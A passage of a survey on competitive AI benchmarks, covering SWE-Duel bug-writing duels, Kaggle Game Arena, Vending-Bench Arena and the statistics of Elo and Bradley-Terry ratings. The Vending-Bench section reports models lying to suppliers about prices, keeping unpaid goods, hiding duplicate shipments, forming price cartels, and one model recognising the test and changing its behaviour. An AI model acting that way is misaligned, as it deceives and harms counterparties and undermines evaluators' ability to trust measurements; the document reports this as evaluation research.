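| 3 | GPT-5.5 | 13 | 12.0% | 96.4% |
| 4 | Kimi K2.7 Code | 13 | 17.9% | 88.3% |
| 5 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | 15 | 18.5% | 89.9% |
| 6 | GLM-5.2 | 13 | 17.1% | 87.4% |
| 7 | Qwen3.7 Max | 15 | 13.3% | 89.0% |
| 8 | Claude Opus 4.8 (Claude Code) | 15 | 7.3% | 83.9% |
| 9 | Nemotron 3 Ultra | 7 | 14.3% | 75.6% |
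| 10 | MiniMax M3 | 5 | 6.0% | 70.5% |
| 11 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 10 | 4.2% | 61.8% |

The leader, GPT-5.5 with OpenAI's Codex CLI harness, was the best at solving tasks. It repaired 118 of the 120 bugs it faced, or 98.3%, which is the better measure of its skill. Minn and colleagues also give a figure of 98.7% (148 wins in 150 turns), which includes 30 turns it won automatically because its opponents had failed to produce a task.

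Claude Opus 4.8 ranked seventh at solving tasks but came second by writing the hardest ones. Ten opponents attempted each of its 15 tasks, and it won 41 of those 150 turns, or 27.3%. When run in Claude Code, Anthropic's own harness, the same model won 7.3% of its turns as Red.

The order at the top is uncertain. The ranking is based on matches won. The leader won eight, drew one and lost one, while Opus 4.8 won eight and lost two but scored more points over all their turns, 174 to 165. No model is statistically distinguishable from the one ranked next to it, and the 95% interval for the leader's rank runs from first to fifth.

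Other contests suggest that solving problems and writing them are partly separate skills. In MathDuels, GPT-5.4 was the best solver, but Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote the hardest problems and came first overall. In *League of LLMs* (2025), where models wrote programming questions for one another, o3-mini solved questions well but wrote some of the easiest. A model that writes good problems in one subject may not do so in another. Gemini 3.1 Pro was the best author in MathDuels and the weakest in SWE-Duel, though the two contests differed in their opponents and setup as well as their subject.

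### What missing tasks do to the ranking

If an agent can't produce a valid task for a project in five attempts, each of its opponents wins that turn automatically. This happened in 281 of the 1,500 turns. Minn and colleagues count these turns because they consider writing a valid task part of the skill they are measuring, and because leaving them out would make agents that rarely write one look better than they are.

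Under this rule, a missing task loses its author only the turns it might have won, because an opponent gets one point whether a task is missing or too easy. MiniMax M3 failed to write ten of its tasks, which gave its opponents 100 automatic wins. Its other five tasks won 6% of their turns. At that rate, the missing tasks would have won MiniMax M3 about six more turns out of 300.

Removing the automatic wins distorts the ranking in a different way. Minn and colleagues also rated the participants on individual turns. When they excluded the automatic wins from these ratings, Nemotron 3 Ultra rose from ninth place to third and MiniMax M3 from tenth to seventh, while Opus 4.8 fell from first to fifth.

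This is probably because Blue's job is much easier. Blue agents won 85% of the turns in which there was a task, and an agent that writes few tasks plays more of those turns as Blue than as Red. Nemotron played 127 of them as Blue and 70 as Red, and won 54% overall. GPT-5.5 with Codex CLI also won 54%, but it played the two roles about equally often. It was far better than Nemotron at solving tasks and about as good at setting them. A rating that ignores role therefore rewards agents for failing to write tasks. The table avoids this by giving separate rates for each role.

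### Are the sealed tests fair?

Red can also win unfairly if its sealed tests reject a correct repair. Models often write tests that are too strict. In *Judging Is Not Enumerating* (2026), models wrote sets of tests in one pass, without reasoning first. The tests accepted only 19% to 42% of correct solutions because the models had invented requirements that weren't in the task description.

SWE-Duel's tests seem much better. Two of the researchers examined 50 of the 158 turns that Blue lost only on the sealed tests. They found 45 bugs that Blue had missed, three correct repairs that the tests had rejected, and two unclear cases. The third check probably helps, because a new session is unlikely to meet a requirement that nobody has stated. But that session uses the same model as the author, so it may share the author's unstated assumptions, while an opponent from another company might not.

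One task by Nemotron shows how hard it can be to judge fairness. It concerned a setting that exempts some web addresses from a security check. The comments in the code contradicted the visible tests about which addresses should be exempt, and the sealed test matched the comments. Nine of the ten opponents lost, which gave Nemotron nine of its ten wins as Red. Eight of those nine had examined the faulty line, and five reported the contradiction as a minor documentation error. Minn and colleagues consider the bug genuine, but acknowledge that the task doesn't really test whether an agent can find it.

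### Do better models write harder tasks?

This is hard to determine from the tournament, because its participants differ in many ways besides strength. Minn and colleagues therefore compared three versions of GLM, a family of models from the Chinese company Z.ai. Each version wrote tasks for the same projects in the same harness, and one outside agent, DeepSeek V4 Pro with mini-swe-agent, tried to solve them all.

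| Author | Tasks | Tasks the solver failed | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.1 | 12 | 1 (8.3%) | 1.5% to 35.4% |
| GLM-5.2 | 13 | 0 (0%) | 0% to 22.8% |
| GLM-5.3 | 14 | 6 (42.9%) | 21.4% to 67.4% |

The solver failed 6 of GLM-5.3's 14 tasks (42.9%) but only 1 of the 25 (4.0%) written by GLM-5.1 and GLM-5.2. If the tasks were equally hard, the chance of at least six of the seven failures falling on GLM-5.3's tasks would be about 0.5%. The results were similar when the three versions played one another. GLM-5.1 failed GLM-5.3's tasks in 7 of 14 turns and GLM-5.2 failed them in 4 of 14, while GLM-5.3 failed the older versions' tasks in only 2 of 25.

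So GLM-5.3 very probably writes harder tasks than its predecessors. It is much less clear whether difficulty rises steadily with ability, because the evidence is one jump in one model family, and GLM-5.2's tasks were no harder than GLM-5.1's. Most of the jump also comes from one type of bug, security vulnerabilities, which was the label on five of GLM-5.3's six successful tasks. Among the other types, the solver failed one of GLM-5.3's seven tasks and one of the older versions' 19.

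Minn and colleagues cautiously conclude that tasks get harder as models get better at writing them, which is nearly true by definition because this ability is measured by how hard the tasks are. For the benchmark to keep up with progress, tasks must get harder as models get better at programming in general, and the main tournament gives only weak support for that. Across its 11 participants, the rank correlation between success as Blue and success as Red is about 0.37, too low to be statistically significant with so few participants. GPT-5.5 was by far the best solver in both harnesses, but its tasks were easier than those of most open-weight competitors.

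MathDuels provides some evidence from mathematics. Xu and colleagues measured how often at least one of the three best solvers among the older models got a problem wrong. This happened with 27.6% of the problems written by the two newest models and 8.0% of those written by the other models. (The first figure covers 275 problems, so it must include more than the main run, in which each model wrote 30.) Even so, about 39% of all the problems didn't help separate the models, because every solver got them right.

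### The limit set by self-repair

SWE-Duel's third check limits how hard a task can be, because the model that writes the task has to be able to find and repair its own bug. Minn and colleagues accept this limit to keep out tasks that nobody could reasonably solve.

The limit isn't strict, because the check runs only once and an agent can pass it by luck. If Red wrote bugs that a new session of the same agent would repair only 20% of the time, it would have a 67% chance of getting at least one admitted in five attempts. To see how often this happens, Minn and colleagues repeated the check three times on 44 admitted tasks. The agents that wrote the tasks repaired 35 of them every time, 8 twice and 1 not at all. Opus 4.8, the strongest of these agents, wrote the one that was never repaired. If a task like that beat all ten opponents, it would account for almost a quarter of Opus 4.8's wins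 as Red.

Overall, models repaired their own bugs in 91.7% of the repeated checks. A model facing an opponent as good as itself at finding bugs could therefore win only about 8% of its turns as Red, and fewer still if models become more consistent. Better models might write subtler bugs, but they would also have to repair them reliably. The best solver in the tournament failed only two of 120 tasks, and its model was no longer OpenAI's strongest when the paper appeared. SWE-Duel could therefore saturate like a fixed benchmark, with Blue winning nearly every turn.

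This limit comes from the way SWE-Duel checks its tasks and doesn't apply to every test written by models. About 4.2% of the problems in Zhou and colleagues' study were solvable but too hard for the model that wrote them. *BenchEvolver* (2026) describes a method for producing such problems deliberately. A model takes an existing programming problem and changes its solution so that the old approach no longer works. It then writes a new problem to fit the new solution, and runs that solution to get the correct answers for the tests. The model therefore has the answer without solving the problem from its description. The new problems were harder for models than the originals, even when the models had written them themselves.

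SWE-Duel also has a correct answer, because the first check confirms that the feature works before the bug goes in. The third check is meant to show that a reviewer could work out what is wrong from the visible material. Dropping it would remove the limit but also let in more tasks with hidden requirements.

*SwingArena* (Xu, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) relies on human work instead. One model repairs a real fault reported on the software site GitHub, another writes tests to expose mistakes in the repair, and then they switch roles. The tests have to accept a human programmer's repair, which guards against invented requirements. However, the faults come from a fixed collection, so they don't get harder as models improve.

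Minn and colleagues suggest two ways to delay or prevent saturation in SWE-Duel. The first is to use larger projects than the current 15, which were chosen partly because their tests run quickly. Bugs would be harder to find in a larger project, but this would also make the check by the bug's author harder. The second is to tell the session doing the third check that there is a bug, or even what type it is, while telling the opponent nothing. Red could then use bugs that it would miss without a hint, as long as it can repair them with one.

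## What is measured when AI models play or trade against one another directly?

In *direct play*, a model makes every move itself, whereas in CodeClash and StarSkirmish it writes a program that plays for it. The model reads the state of the game, replies with a move, and waits for its opponent. Direct play can show whether a model spots a bluff, adjusts its offer in a negotiation, or remembers what it ordered two months earlier.

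Direct play is also much more expensive than running bots, because every move requires a paid call to the model. Once a bot exists, another thousand games cost very little. On Kaggle Game Arena, a match of 100 poker hands takes about 258 calls per player and costs about $35. Organisers therefore play fewer games, so luck has more influence on the results.

### Kaggle Game Arena

Google DeepMind and Kaggle, Google's site for data-science competitions, opened Game Arena in August 2025 with a chess exhibition. According to Take Take Take's *Kaggle Game Arena AI Exhibition Tournament*, eight models played a knockout with at most four games per match. The best player often loses a match that short. A model that wins 60% of its games against every opponent would win a match 68% of the time, but all three rounds only 32% of the time, assuming no draws and one extra game to settle a tied match. Google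 promised in *Rethinking how we measure AI intelligence* to base the actual ranking on a separate contest in which every pair of models would play more than a hundred matches.

In February 2026, Game Arena added poker and Werewolf, a conversation game in which a few players secretly work against the others. Kelly (2026), in *Advancing AI benchmarking with Game Arena*, explained that real decisions, unlike chess moves, are rarely based on complete information. The Decoder's *Gemini models dominate new AI rankings for strategic board games* reported that Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash then held the top places in all the rankings.

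In *Schedule, Rank, Profile*, Plomecka, Yan and colleagues (2026) describe a newer suite of ten games, which doesn't include Werewolf. Both players can see the full state of the game in five of them (chess, checkers, Four in a Row, Dots and Boxes, and Lines of Action). In the other five, some information is hidden.

| Game | What a model can't see | Aim |
|---|---|---|
| Poker | The opponent's two private cards | Win chips over 100 hands |
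| Dark Hex | The opponent's stones, until it tries to play on an occupied cell | Connect two sides of the board |
| Bargaining | How much the other side values each item | Agree on a valuable share of books, hats and basketballs |
| Word Association | For the guesser, which words belong to its team | Find the team's words from one-word clues |
| Coin Game | The other team's board | Collect the coins that either teammate prefers |

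In the last two games, two copies of one model form a team.

Game Arena reduces every match to a win, a draw or a loss, then fits a single strength rating for each model to all the results. Each type of game has the same total weight, so the 29,932 poker matches together count as much as the 8,838 chess games.

Reducing results to wins, losses and draws loses information, especially in Bargaining, where both sides get nothing if they fail to agree. Suppose a deal is worth 6 points to one model and 8 to the other. Both gain by accepting it, but if the higher score counts as the win, the first model loses. It would get a draw by refusing every offer. The ranking could therefore reward a model for rejecting deals that would benefit a real client.

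The next table shows the top six of 39 models on 11 November 2026, plus Claude Opus 5.5. The poker data end on 8 October, before several of these models had played. In each individual game, the weakest model is rated 0.

| Rank | Model | Overall | Chess | Dots and Boxes | Bargaining | Poker |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Gemini 4 Carbon | 424 | 1,648 | 0 | 317 | – |
| 2 | Gemini 4 Argon | 361 | 1,372 | 613 | 244 | – |
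| 3 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 356 | 1,315 | 907 | 252 | – |
| 4 | GPT-6 Astra | 313 | 1,437 | 716 | 246 | 439 |
| 5 | GPT-5.5 | 284 | 1,245 | 488 | 274 | 412 |
| 6 | GPT-6.1 Sol | 278 | 1,235 | 633 | 239 | – |
| 11 | Claude Opus 5.5 | 226 | 976 | 668 | 234 | – |

The overall ratings have 95% intervals of about 7 or 8 points either way, so Gemini 4 Carbon is clearly first, while Argon and Fable 5.2 are too close to rank. Carbon came first in six of its nine games and second in two, but last in Dots and Boxes, where it used about 46,000 tokens per turn, more than twice as many as any other model.

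Claude Opus 5.5 led version 5 of the Intelligence Index in October but came eleventh here, three places behind the older Opus 5. It reasoned far less than some of its rivals, using about 1,500 tokens per turn in chess compared with Carbon's 16,000. That may explain part of its low rank, though Fable 5.2 did much better in chess with only 2,200.

### How many games are enough?

In poker, a model can play badly and still win because it got better cards. To correct for this, Game Arena deals the same hands again with the seats exchanged. If model A wins 340 chips with the better cards, and model B wins 280 with them in the replay, A is 60 chips ahead over the two hands and the value of the cards has cancelled out. In other games where the order of play or the starting position matters, the platform can run a second match from the same random start with the models' places swapped.

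Replaying removes much of the luck of the deal, but not the luck of a bluff that happens to work, or the variation in what a model does when it sees the same position twice. Only more games can reduce that. If the better model wins a share $p$ of games and there are no draws, the number of games needed for an 80% chance of passing the usual 95% test is roughly

$$n = \left(\frac{1.96 \times 0.5 + 0.84\sqrt{p(1-p)}}{p - 0.5}\right)^2$$

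The table applies this to poker matches at $35 each.

| Rating gap | Better model wins | Matches needed | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 76% | 27 | $950 |
| 100 | 64% | 98 | $3,400 |
| 50 | 57% | 380 | $13,300 |
| 20 | 53% | 2,370 | $83,000 |

Halving the gap between two models roughly quadruples the number of matches needed to confirm which is better. GPT-6 Astra leads GPT-5.6 Sol by 22 points in poker, and confirming that lead would take nearly 2,000 matches between them. Game Arena plays at most 200 matches per pair in poker, 80 in Bargaining and Four in a Row, and 40 in the other games. The fit also uses results against shared opponents, which reduces the uncertainty, but the two models' intervals still overlap.

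Game Arena saves money by scheduling fewer matches for a pair once the fit gives one model a probability above 95% of being better. Pairs within 40 rating points of each other played about 96% of their maximum number of matches, and pairs at least 500 points apart played about 16%. The platform played 147,015 matches for $1.44 million, instead of 384,200 for $3.81 million. Plomecka and colleagues tested the method on an older chess tournament in which all 18 models had played one another in full. With 24% of the games, it gave almost the same order (a rank correlation of 0.997). They acknowledge that they set the maximum numbers of matches on practical grounds, not by a calculation like the one above.

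Direct matches can also show differences that don't appear in an overall rating. In an earlier release, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol had almost the same overall rating, 247 and 243. Opus 5 beat Sol in all the open board games except chess, while Sol beat Opus 5 in Bargaining and, by 118 to 82, in poker. Two equal players would produce a poker score that lopsided only about 1% of the time. But Game Arena has 378 pairs in poker, so a few such scores would turn up even if every model were equally good.

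### Vending-Bench Arena

Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents in business, runs a contest that lasts much longer than a card game. In the single-player version, described in *Vending-Bench 2*, a model starts with $500 and a simulated vending machine in San Francisco, pays a $2 daily fee, and has one simulated year to make money. Its score is its final bank balance. The run ends early if the model fails to pay the fee for more than ten days in a row.

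The model searches for suppliers, negotiates by email, moves deliveries from storage to the machine, and sets prices. It can keep notes and reminders. It isn't told which suppliers are honest, and some quote absurd prices or go out of business. Sales depend on the price, the weather, the season and the day of the week. A full year takes 3,000 to 6,000 messages.

In Vending-Bench Arena, several models run vending machines at the same location. They can email one another, trade goods or start a price war, but each gets its own score.

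The most recent Arena result comes from Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench*, published on 24 September 2026. Each model completed six runs on its own, and then the three played four games against one another.

| Model | Average alone | Average in the Arena |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | $14,428 | $10,530 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,235 | $8,094 |
| Grok 4.7 | $10,537 | $7,930 |

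GPT-6 Sol won three of the four Arena games, but if all three models were equally good, one of them would still win at least three games by chance a third of the time. Sol's large lead in the solo runs makes luck a less likely explanation.

The results don't establish the order of the other two models. They finished $164 apart in the Arena, and Grok was ahead in the solo runs. If a model's balance typically varies by $2,000 from game to game, a $164 difference would pass the 95% test only after more than 1,100 Arena games. One solo year with Opus 5.5 costs $476, so at that price Opus 5.5's share of those games would cost over half a million dollars.

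Long runs also expose failures that short tests miss. In *Vending-Bench* (Petersson, 2025), the original single-player version, even the best models failed in some runs. They misread delivery schedules, forgot orders, or fell into "meltdown" loops from which they rarely recovered. The failures showed no clear link to when a model's working memory filled up.

### Lies, cartels and a model that recognised the test

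A vending machine's balance doesn't show how the model earned the money, so Andon Labs also reads the emails and the models' reasoning. Because models often misremember prices, the lab counts a false statement as a lie only if the model could see the true figure or its reasoning shows that it invented the number.

Claude Opus 5.5 met that standard several times. In one run, it was paying $1.35 per soda but told a rival supplier that it was paying $1.00, and the supplier matched the invented price. In another, it multiplied its real prices by about 0.79 and presented the results as its previous distributor's prices. GPT-6 Sol was the first GPT model that Andon Labs had seen lie to suppliers, and it also kept goods it hadn't paid for. Grok 4.7 wrote a policy of hiding duplicate shipments into its own notes.

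Lying wasn't necessary for a high score. GPT-6 Astra never lied, according to Andon Labs, and had the best solo average, $15,515.

Collusion requires a competitor, so it could appear only in the Arena. Claude Opus 5 proposed or joined price cartels in all six of its Arena games. Opus 5.5 considered collusion about thirty times and rejected it every time. It earned less than Opus 5, but a customer might well prefer it. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) describes a game in which GPT-5.6 Sol suggested a minimum price to its rivals and soon undercut it. A cartel can raise every member's balance without anyone running a better business, so the balance is a poor measure of commercial skill.

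The models are told that only their final balance counts, so the results don't necessarily show how they would treat suppliers under ordinary instructions. Models may also behave differently if they suspect that the business isn't real. In November, the Chinese technology outlet 新智元 reported an Andon Labs post about Claude Fable 5.2 (*AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12*, 2026). The model recognised Vending-Bench 2 and recalled from the published paper that every product had a reference price and a set sensitivity to price changes. It suspected that a supplier's bankruptcy was a trap and that customers' complaints were test questions. It placed only small orders, missed the wholesale discounts, and came twelfth.

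This contamination is odd because knowing about the test accompanied a poor score. The suspicion may have caused the small orders, but Fable 5.1 also did badly, averaging $5,422, so Fable 5.2 might have finished well below the top anyway.

Andon Labs has since moved to real money with *Make Me a Million-Bench*, in which models start businesses and compete for profit. Faisal (2026), in *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours*, reports that Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Neon each opened five businesses on 30 November, with $1,000 per business. All 15 lost money. GPT-6.2 Astra came first with an average loss of $89 and no sales, while Fable 5.2's businesses made 11 sales and lost $203 on average. A model that did nothing would have ranked first, so this first ranking mostly rewards low spending. A longer contest would give the businesses time to earn back what they spent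 on advertising.

### Are games too narrow?

Skill at a game doesn't require general ability, which makes a high rank in one less impressive. Specialist programs that can't write an email can still excel at games. Slashdot's *AI Has Finally Learned To Play Stratego* (2026) reports that Ataraxos, a program that learned the game by playing itself 163 million times, beat a four-time world champion by 15 games to 1, with four draws. Checkers and Four in a Row are already solved, meaning a program can play them perfectly.

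Defenders of Game Arena can accept all this, because the arena is meant to test how well one model copes with ten sets of rules without a separate training run for each game, not to find the best checkers player. On that view, Carbon's first- or second-place finishes in eight of nine games matter more than its chess rating.

This reply is reasonable, but it depends partly on developers not having trained their models on these particular games. Such training would be easy because the rules are public. A good test would be to add a new game without warning and check whether the old ranking predicts the results.

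The games must also differ enough from one another. Plomecka and colleagues asked 15 games researchers and enthusiasts to rate each game's demands from 0 to 5. The five open board games, which carry half the weight, all scored at least 4 for planning and at most 1 for reasoning under uncertainty. Only Word Association scored above 2 for language. The overall rating therefore depends heavily on one kind of skill, and a model that is good at chess will probably get credit for that skill several times.

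Carbon's last place in Dots and Boxes is harder to explain on this account. The raters gave that game almost the same profile as Lines of Action, in which Carbon came first by 157 points. Either the ratings miss something important about Dots and Boxes, or the result has a technical cause, such as a limit on the length of the model's answers. Reading the records of the games Carbon lost could show which explanation is right.

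## How do wins become ratings, and what can a rating hide?

Code arenas, human votes and direct play all produce a list of who beat whom. The *Bradley-Terry model* turns this list into ratings. It gives each competitor a single strength and uses the Elo formula to calculate the chance that one beats another from only the difference between their strengths.

### Fitting all the results at once

A program searches for the strengths that make the actual results most probable. If model $i$ beat model $j$ in $w_{ij}$ games, and $P_{ij}$ is the chance of that result according to the Elo formula, the program maximizes

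$$\sum_{i<j}\left[w_{ij}\log P_{ij} + w_{ji}\log(1-P_{ij})\right]$$

Suppose three invented models, Alder, Hazel and Maple, play 20 games per pair. The best-fitting ratings put Alder 115 points above Hazel, and Hazel 115 above Maple.

| Pair | Actual win rate | Fitted win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Alder against Hazel | 75% | 66% |
| Hazel against Maple | 75% | 66% |
| Alder against Maple | 70% | 79% |

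Alder won 29 of its 40 games. The three-way fit also implies 29 wins for Alder, though its prediction for every pair is off by 9 points. Balduzzi, Tuyls and colleagues (2018) prove in *Re-evaluating Evaluation* that fitted ratings reproduce each competitor's overall win rate when every pair counts equally. Many different sets of results have the same totals, and they all lead to the same ratings.

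Two models that haven't played each other can be rated on the same scale as long as a chain of shared opponents links them. If Alder and Maple hadn't played each other, the fit would have put them 382 points apart and predicted that Alder would win 90% of the time.

The older method, from chess, changes the ratings after every game:

$$R_{\text{new}} = R + K(S - P)$$

Here $S$ is 1 for a win and 0 for a loss, $P$ is the expected chance of winning, and $K$ is a step size, often 16 or 32. Suppose two models start at 1,200 with $K$ = 32 and win one game each. The winner of the first game rises to 1,216, then loses the second and drops to about 1,198.5, while its opponent finishes at about 1,201.5. The order of the games creates a 3-point gap between two models with identical records. This method gives recent games more weight, which makes sense for people, whose skill changes, but less so for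 a fixed version of a model. Yang and colleagues fitted all the CodeClash results at once so that the ratings wouldn't depend on the order of the games or on a step size.

### How certain is a rating?

Researchers often use the *bootstrap* to estimate how much luck affects the ratings. They draw a new set of results at random from the real ones, allowing repeats, and fit the ratings again. They do this many times, and the spread of each model's ratings shows how much luck could have changed its original rating.

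Yang and colleagues did this 1,000 times with whole tournaments. Rounds in the same tournament aren't independent, because both models keep their code from one round to the next. Treating each tournament's 15 rounds as separate results would make the error bars almost four times too small.

They also ran a second version using new results simulated from the fitted ratings. On average, the resampled rankings agreed with the original order on 98.3% of pairs in the first version and 97.8% in the second. But most of the 28 pairs among the eight models are far apart. Claude Sonnet 4.5, for example, is 437 points above Qwen3 Coder, so resampling will hardly ever swap them. First place is less secure, because Sonnet 4.5 is only 29 points ahead of GPT-5, a little more than one standard error. The original leader stayed first in 90% of the resamples and 84% of the simulations.

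The 98% figure also applies only to the six arenas used, and whether Sonnet 4.5 or GPT-5 ranks higher varies from game to game. Sonnet 4.5's lead averages 32 points across the arenas. If the six games were a random sample of the games CodeClash could have used, the standard error of that average would be about 110 points, compared with about 25 from luck in the tournaments.

Refitting ratings on part of the data can test for problems that resampling misses. In *BIGCODEARENA*, Zhuo, Jin and colleagues (2025) rated ten models using 4,731 human votes on pairs of programs the models had written. They repeated the fit using only votes where both programs ran in the same environment, and again using only votes where both were in the same programming language. The rankings were broadly consistent, so differences in environment or language probably don't explain the rankings.

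### When models beat one another in a circle

Now suppose Alder beats Hazel 90% of the time, Hazel beats Maple 90% of the time, and Maple beats Alder 90% of the time, as in rock-paper-scissors. If each pair plays 100 games, every model wins 100 of its 200. All three get the same rating, which predicts a 50% chance of winning for each model in every match. More games would shrink the error bars but wouldn't improve the predictions.

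Balduzzi and colleagues give an exact test for when Elo ratings can reproduce a set of win rates. For any three players, the odds that the first beats the second, the second beats the third, and the third beats the first must multiply to 1. In this example the product is 9 × 9 × 9 = 729.

A real example comes from Go, where two versions of DeepMind's AlphaGo and a rival program, Zen, each beat one of the other two and lost to the other. One version of AlphaGo used a network that judges positions (the *value network*), and the other used one that proposes moves (the *policy network*).

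| Match | Actual | Elo prediction | Multidimensional Elo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value version beats policy version | 70% | 41% | 72% |
| Policy version beats Zen | 100% | 67% | 98% |
| Zen beats value version | 60% | 42% | 55% |

Ordinary Elo ratings, fitted to these three and five other versions of AlphaGo, predicted the wrong winner in two of the three matches.

Ratings can also fail without a circle. In the first example, Alder beat Hazel, Hazel beat Maple and Alder beat Maple, so the order was clear, but the odds didn't multiply as the formula requires. According to the full title of *On the Limitations of Elo* (2022), real-world games are "transitive, not additive". In such games, ratings may put players in the right order but predict the wrong win rates.

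### Two remedies from 2018

The last column of the Go table uses *multidimensional Elo*, which Balduzzi and colleagues proposed for predicting matches with circles. Its simplest version gives each player a rating $r$ and a position $(x, y)$ on a plane. The logarithm of the odds that $i$ beats $j$ is

$$r_i - r_j + (x_i y_j - y_i x_j)$$

with ratings on a natural-logarithm scale. In the rock-paper-scissors example, the three models have equal ratings but sit evenly spaced around a circle. The extra term gives each an advantage over the next one round and a disadvantage against the one before, and with a radius of about 1.6 it reproduces the 90% win rates. This takes three numbers per model instead of one, so it needs more data.

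Their other proposal, *Nash averaging*, is a way to rate players when the pool contains near-copies. Suppose each winner in the circle wins 99% of the time, and someone enters a copy of Maple. Hazel nearly always beats both Maples, and Alder nearly always loses to both. A Bradley-Terry fit would put Hazel about 180 points above Alder and predict that Hazel wins 74% of their games, although Alder wins 99% of them. This matters for AI rankings because developers often enter several closely related models.

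In Nash averaging, two imaginary managers each choose a mix of models without knowing the other's choice, then each send out one model drawn at random from their mix. The method finds a mix that no other mix beats on average, and rates each model by its average log-odds against that mix. With one copy of Maple, the mix is a third of each model. With two copies, each gets a sixth, and every model still has a rating of zero.

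Copies don't affect the method's ratings, but small changes in win rates can affect them greatly. Suppose Alder beats Hazel and Hazel beats Maple, both 82% of the time. If Maple wins 51% of its games against Alder, the three form a cycle and tie. If Maple wins 49%, Alder beats everyone, so the mix consists of Alder alone, and Hazel falls about 260 Elo points behind. Few tournaments could distinguish 51% from 49%. Balduzzi and colleagues acknowledge that the equilibrium can jump like this, and that users may have good reasons to disagree with the weights it assigns.

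Liu, Gemp and colleagues (2025), in *Re-evaluating Open-ended Evaluation of Large Language Models*, extended the idea to language models, where the choice of prompts matters as well as the choice of opponents. They compared 17 models on 500 prompts, then added copies of prompts on which the top model, Gemini 1.5 Pro, did badly. After 250 copies, its Elo rank had dropped sharply, but it still ranked first under their new ratings after 500. Gemini 1.5 Pro was also the judge, so the experiment is better evidence about the rating methods than about the models. The new method also requires comparing every pair of models on every prompt, which takes a large number of comparisons.

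Whether a ranking should ignore repeated prompts depends on why they are repeated. If someone has flooded a leaderboard with copies, the ranking should ignore them. But if thousands of people ask for help with the same kind of spreadsheet, the repetition shows what users need, and an average that counts every request may be more useful to them.

*Deviation Ratings* (Marris, Liu and colleagues, 2025) offers another rating that copies can't distort. It works with any number of players and in games where one side's gain isn't the other's loss, such as trading.

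### Second or fourth in AAAWorld

A rating can also depend on which tasks each model took. In *AAAWorld* (November 2026), Zhou, Ma and colleagues had AI models build small 3D browser games, each based on the core mechanics of a commercial game. Human testers played each one, typically for a little over a minute, and rated its quality as a percentage of the original's.

Testing every model on every task would have taken too much of the testers' time, so they dropped weaker models as the tasks got harder. Eight models attempted 30 easy tasks, the best four attempted 40 medium tasks, and the best two, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, attempted 50 hard ones. Those two, and later three newer models, also attempted a separate set of 15 challenge tasks. All the models used the same harness, OpenCode.

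To get Elo ratings from the scores, *AAAWorld* counts the model with the better-rated game as the winner on each shared task, allowing for uncertainty in the testers' ratings. It then gives each pair of models equal weight in a Bradley-Terry fit, however many tasks they shared. The next table compares ratings from the full schedule of 11 models with those from the 15 challenge tasks alone.

| Model | Tasks taken | Full schedule: rank and rating | 95% interval | Challenge only: rank and rating |
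|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 15 | 1st, 1,789 | 1,719–1,876 | 1st, 1,619 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 15 | 2nd, 1,693 | 1,588–1,812 | 3rd, 1,521 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 135 | 3rd, 1,685 | 1,648–1,732 | 4th, 1,428 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 135 | 4th, 1,657 | 1,613–1,709 | 2nd, 1,571 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 15 | 6th, 1,534 | 1,419–1,640 | 5th, 1,360 |

All five ratings are lower in the last column because that fit leaves out the six other models in the full schedule, most of them much weaker. Both fits set the average rating to 1,500, so including those six raises the ratings of these five by about 171 points on average. The drop isn't evidence that the models did worse.

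Subtracting those 171 points leaves Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Neon each with almost the same rating in both fits. Only the ratings of the two models that took all 135 tasks change. Opus 5.5 is 85 points higher in the challenge-task fit than in the full-schedule fit, and GPT-6 Astra is 85 points lower. GPT-6 Astra did better than Opus 5.5 on the other 120 tasks, but Opus 5.5 won 11 of the 15 challenge tasks.

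This also explains how GPT-6.2 Astra finished ahead of Opus 5.5 on the full schedule despite doing worse on the tasks they shared. GPT-6.2 Astra beat GPT-6 Astra on 11 of the 15 challenge tasks, and GPT-6 Astra's high rating came largely from tasks that GPT-6.2 Astra never attempted. The fit gives the same credit for a win over GPT-6 Astra on any task, even though GPT-6 Astra was weaker on the challenge tasks.

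The challenge ranking compares models on the same tasks, but there are only 15, and two equally good models would split them 11 to 4 or more unevenly about 12% of the time. On the full schedule, the intervals for the models in second, third and fourth place overlap a lot. These intervals come from resampling tasks within each difficulty level, so they reflect luck in the choice of tasks but not the effect of differences between the models' schedules.

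### Six players at once

The usual form of the Bradley-Terry model uses results between pairs of competitors, but many contests have more than two sides. Yang and colleagues ran 20 tournaments of Core War with six models in the same memory. The winner changed from one round to the next 48.4% of the time, compared with 18.2% when two models played. Tournament winners took an average of 28.6% of the points, compared with 78.0% in two-model play.

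Some of this difference comes simply from having more players. If every player had an equal chance in every round, the winner would change 50% of the time with two players and 83% with six. But six-player Core War is closer to its chance level than the two-player game is to its own, so the better programs seem to have less control over the result. One likely reason is that a program can lose to stray attacks, or win because two rivals destroyed each other.

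Yang and colleagues used TrueSkill for these contests. It represents each player's skill as an estimate with an uncertainty, and updates both from the finishing order.

| Model | Two-player Elo | Six-player TrueSkill |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1,641 ± 73 | 28.4 ± 0.7 |
| o3 | 1,348 ± 47 | 27.1 ± 0.6 |
| GPT-5 | 1,199 ± 43 | 24.8 ± 0.6 |
| Grok Code Fast | 1,170 ± 43 | 25.7 ± 0.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1,043 ± 45 | 23.6 ± 0.7 |
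| Qwen3 Coder | 929 ± 51 | 22.3 ± 0.7 |

Only GPT-5 and Grok Code Fast swap places, and in both columns the gap between them is within about one standard error. The order seems to carry over from two players to six, at least in this game. But TrueSkill updates after each round, so its ratings again depend on the order of results. Its error bars may also be too small if they are calculated as if the 15 rounds of a tournament were independent.

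### A scale without a zero

Elo ratings have no natural zero, so they don't measure how good any model is in absolute terms. A 100-point lead means the same win rate whether both models write excellent programs or terrible ones. If every model improved equally, the ratings would stay the same. A model's rating can also rise without the model improving, because adding weak models to a pool with a fixed average raises the others' ratings.

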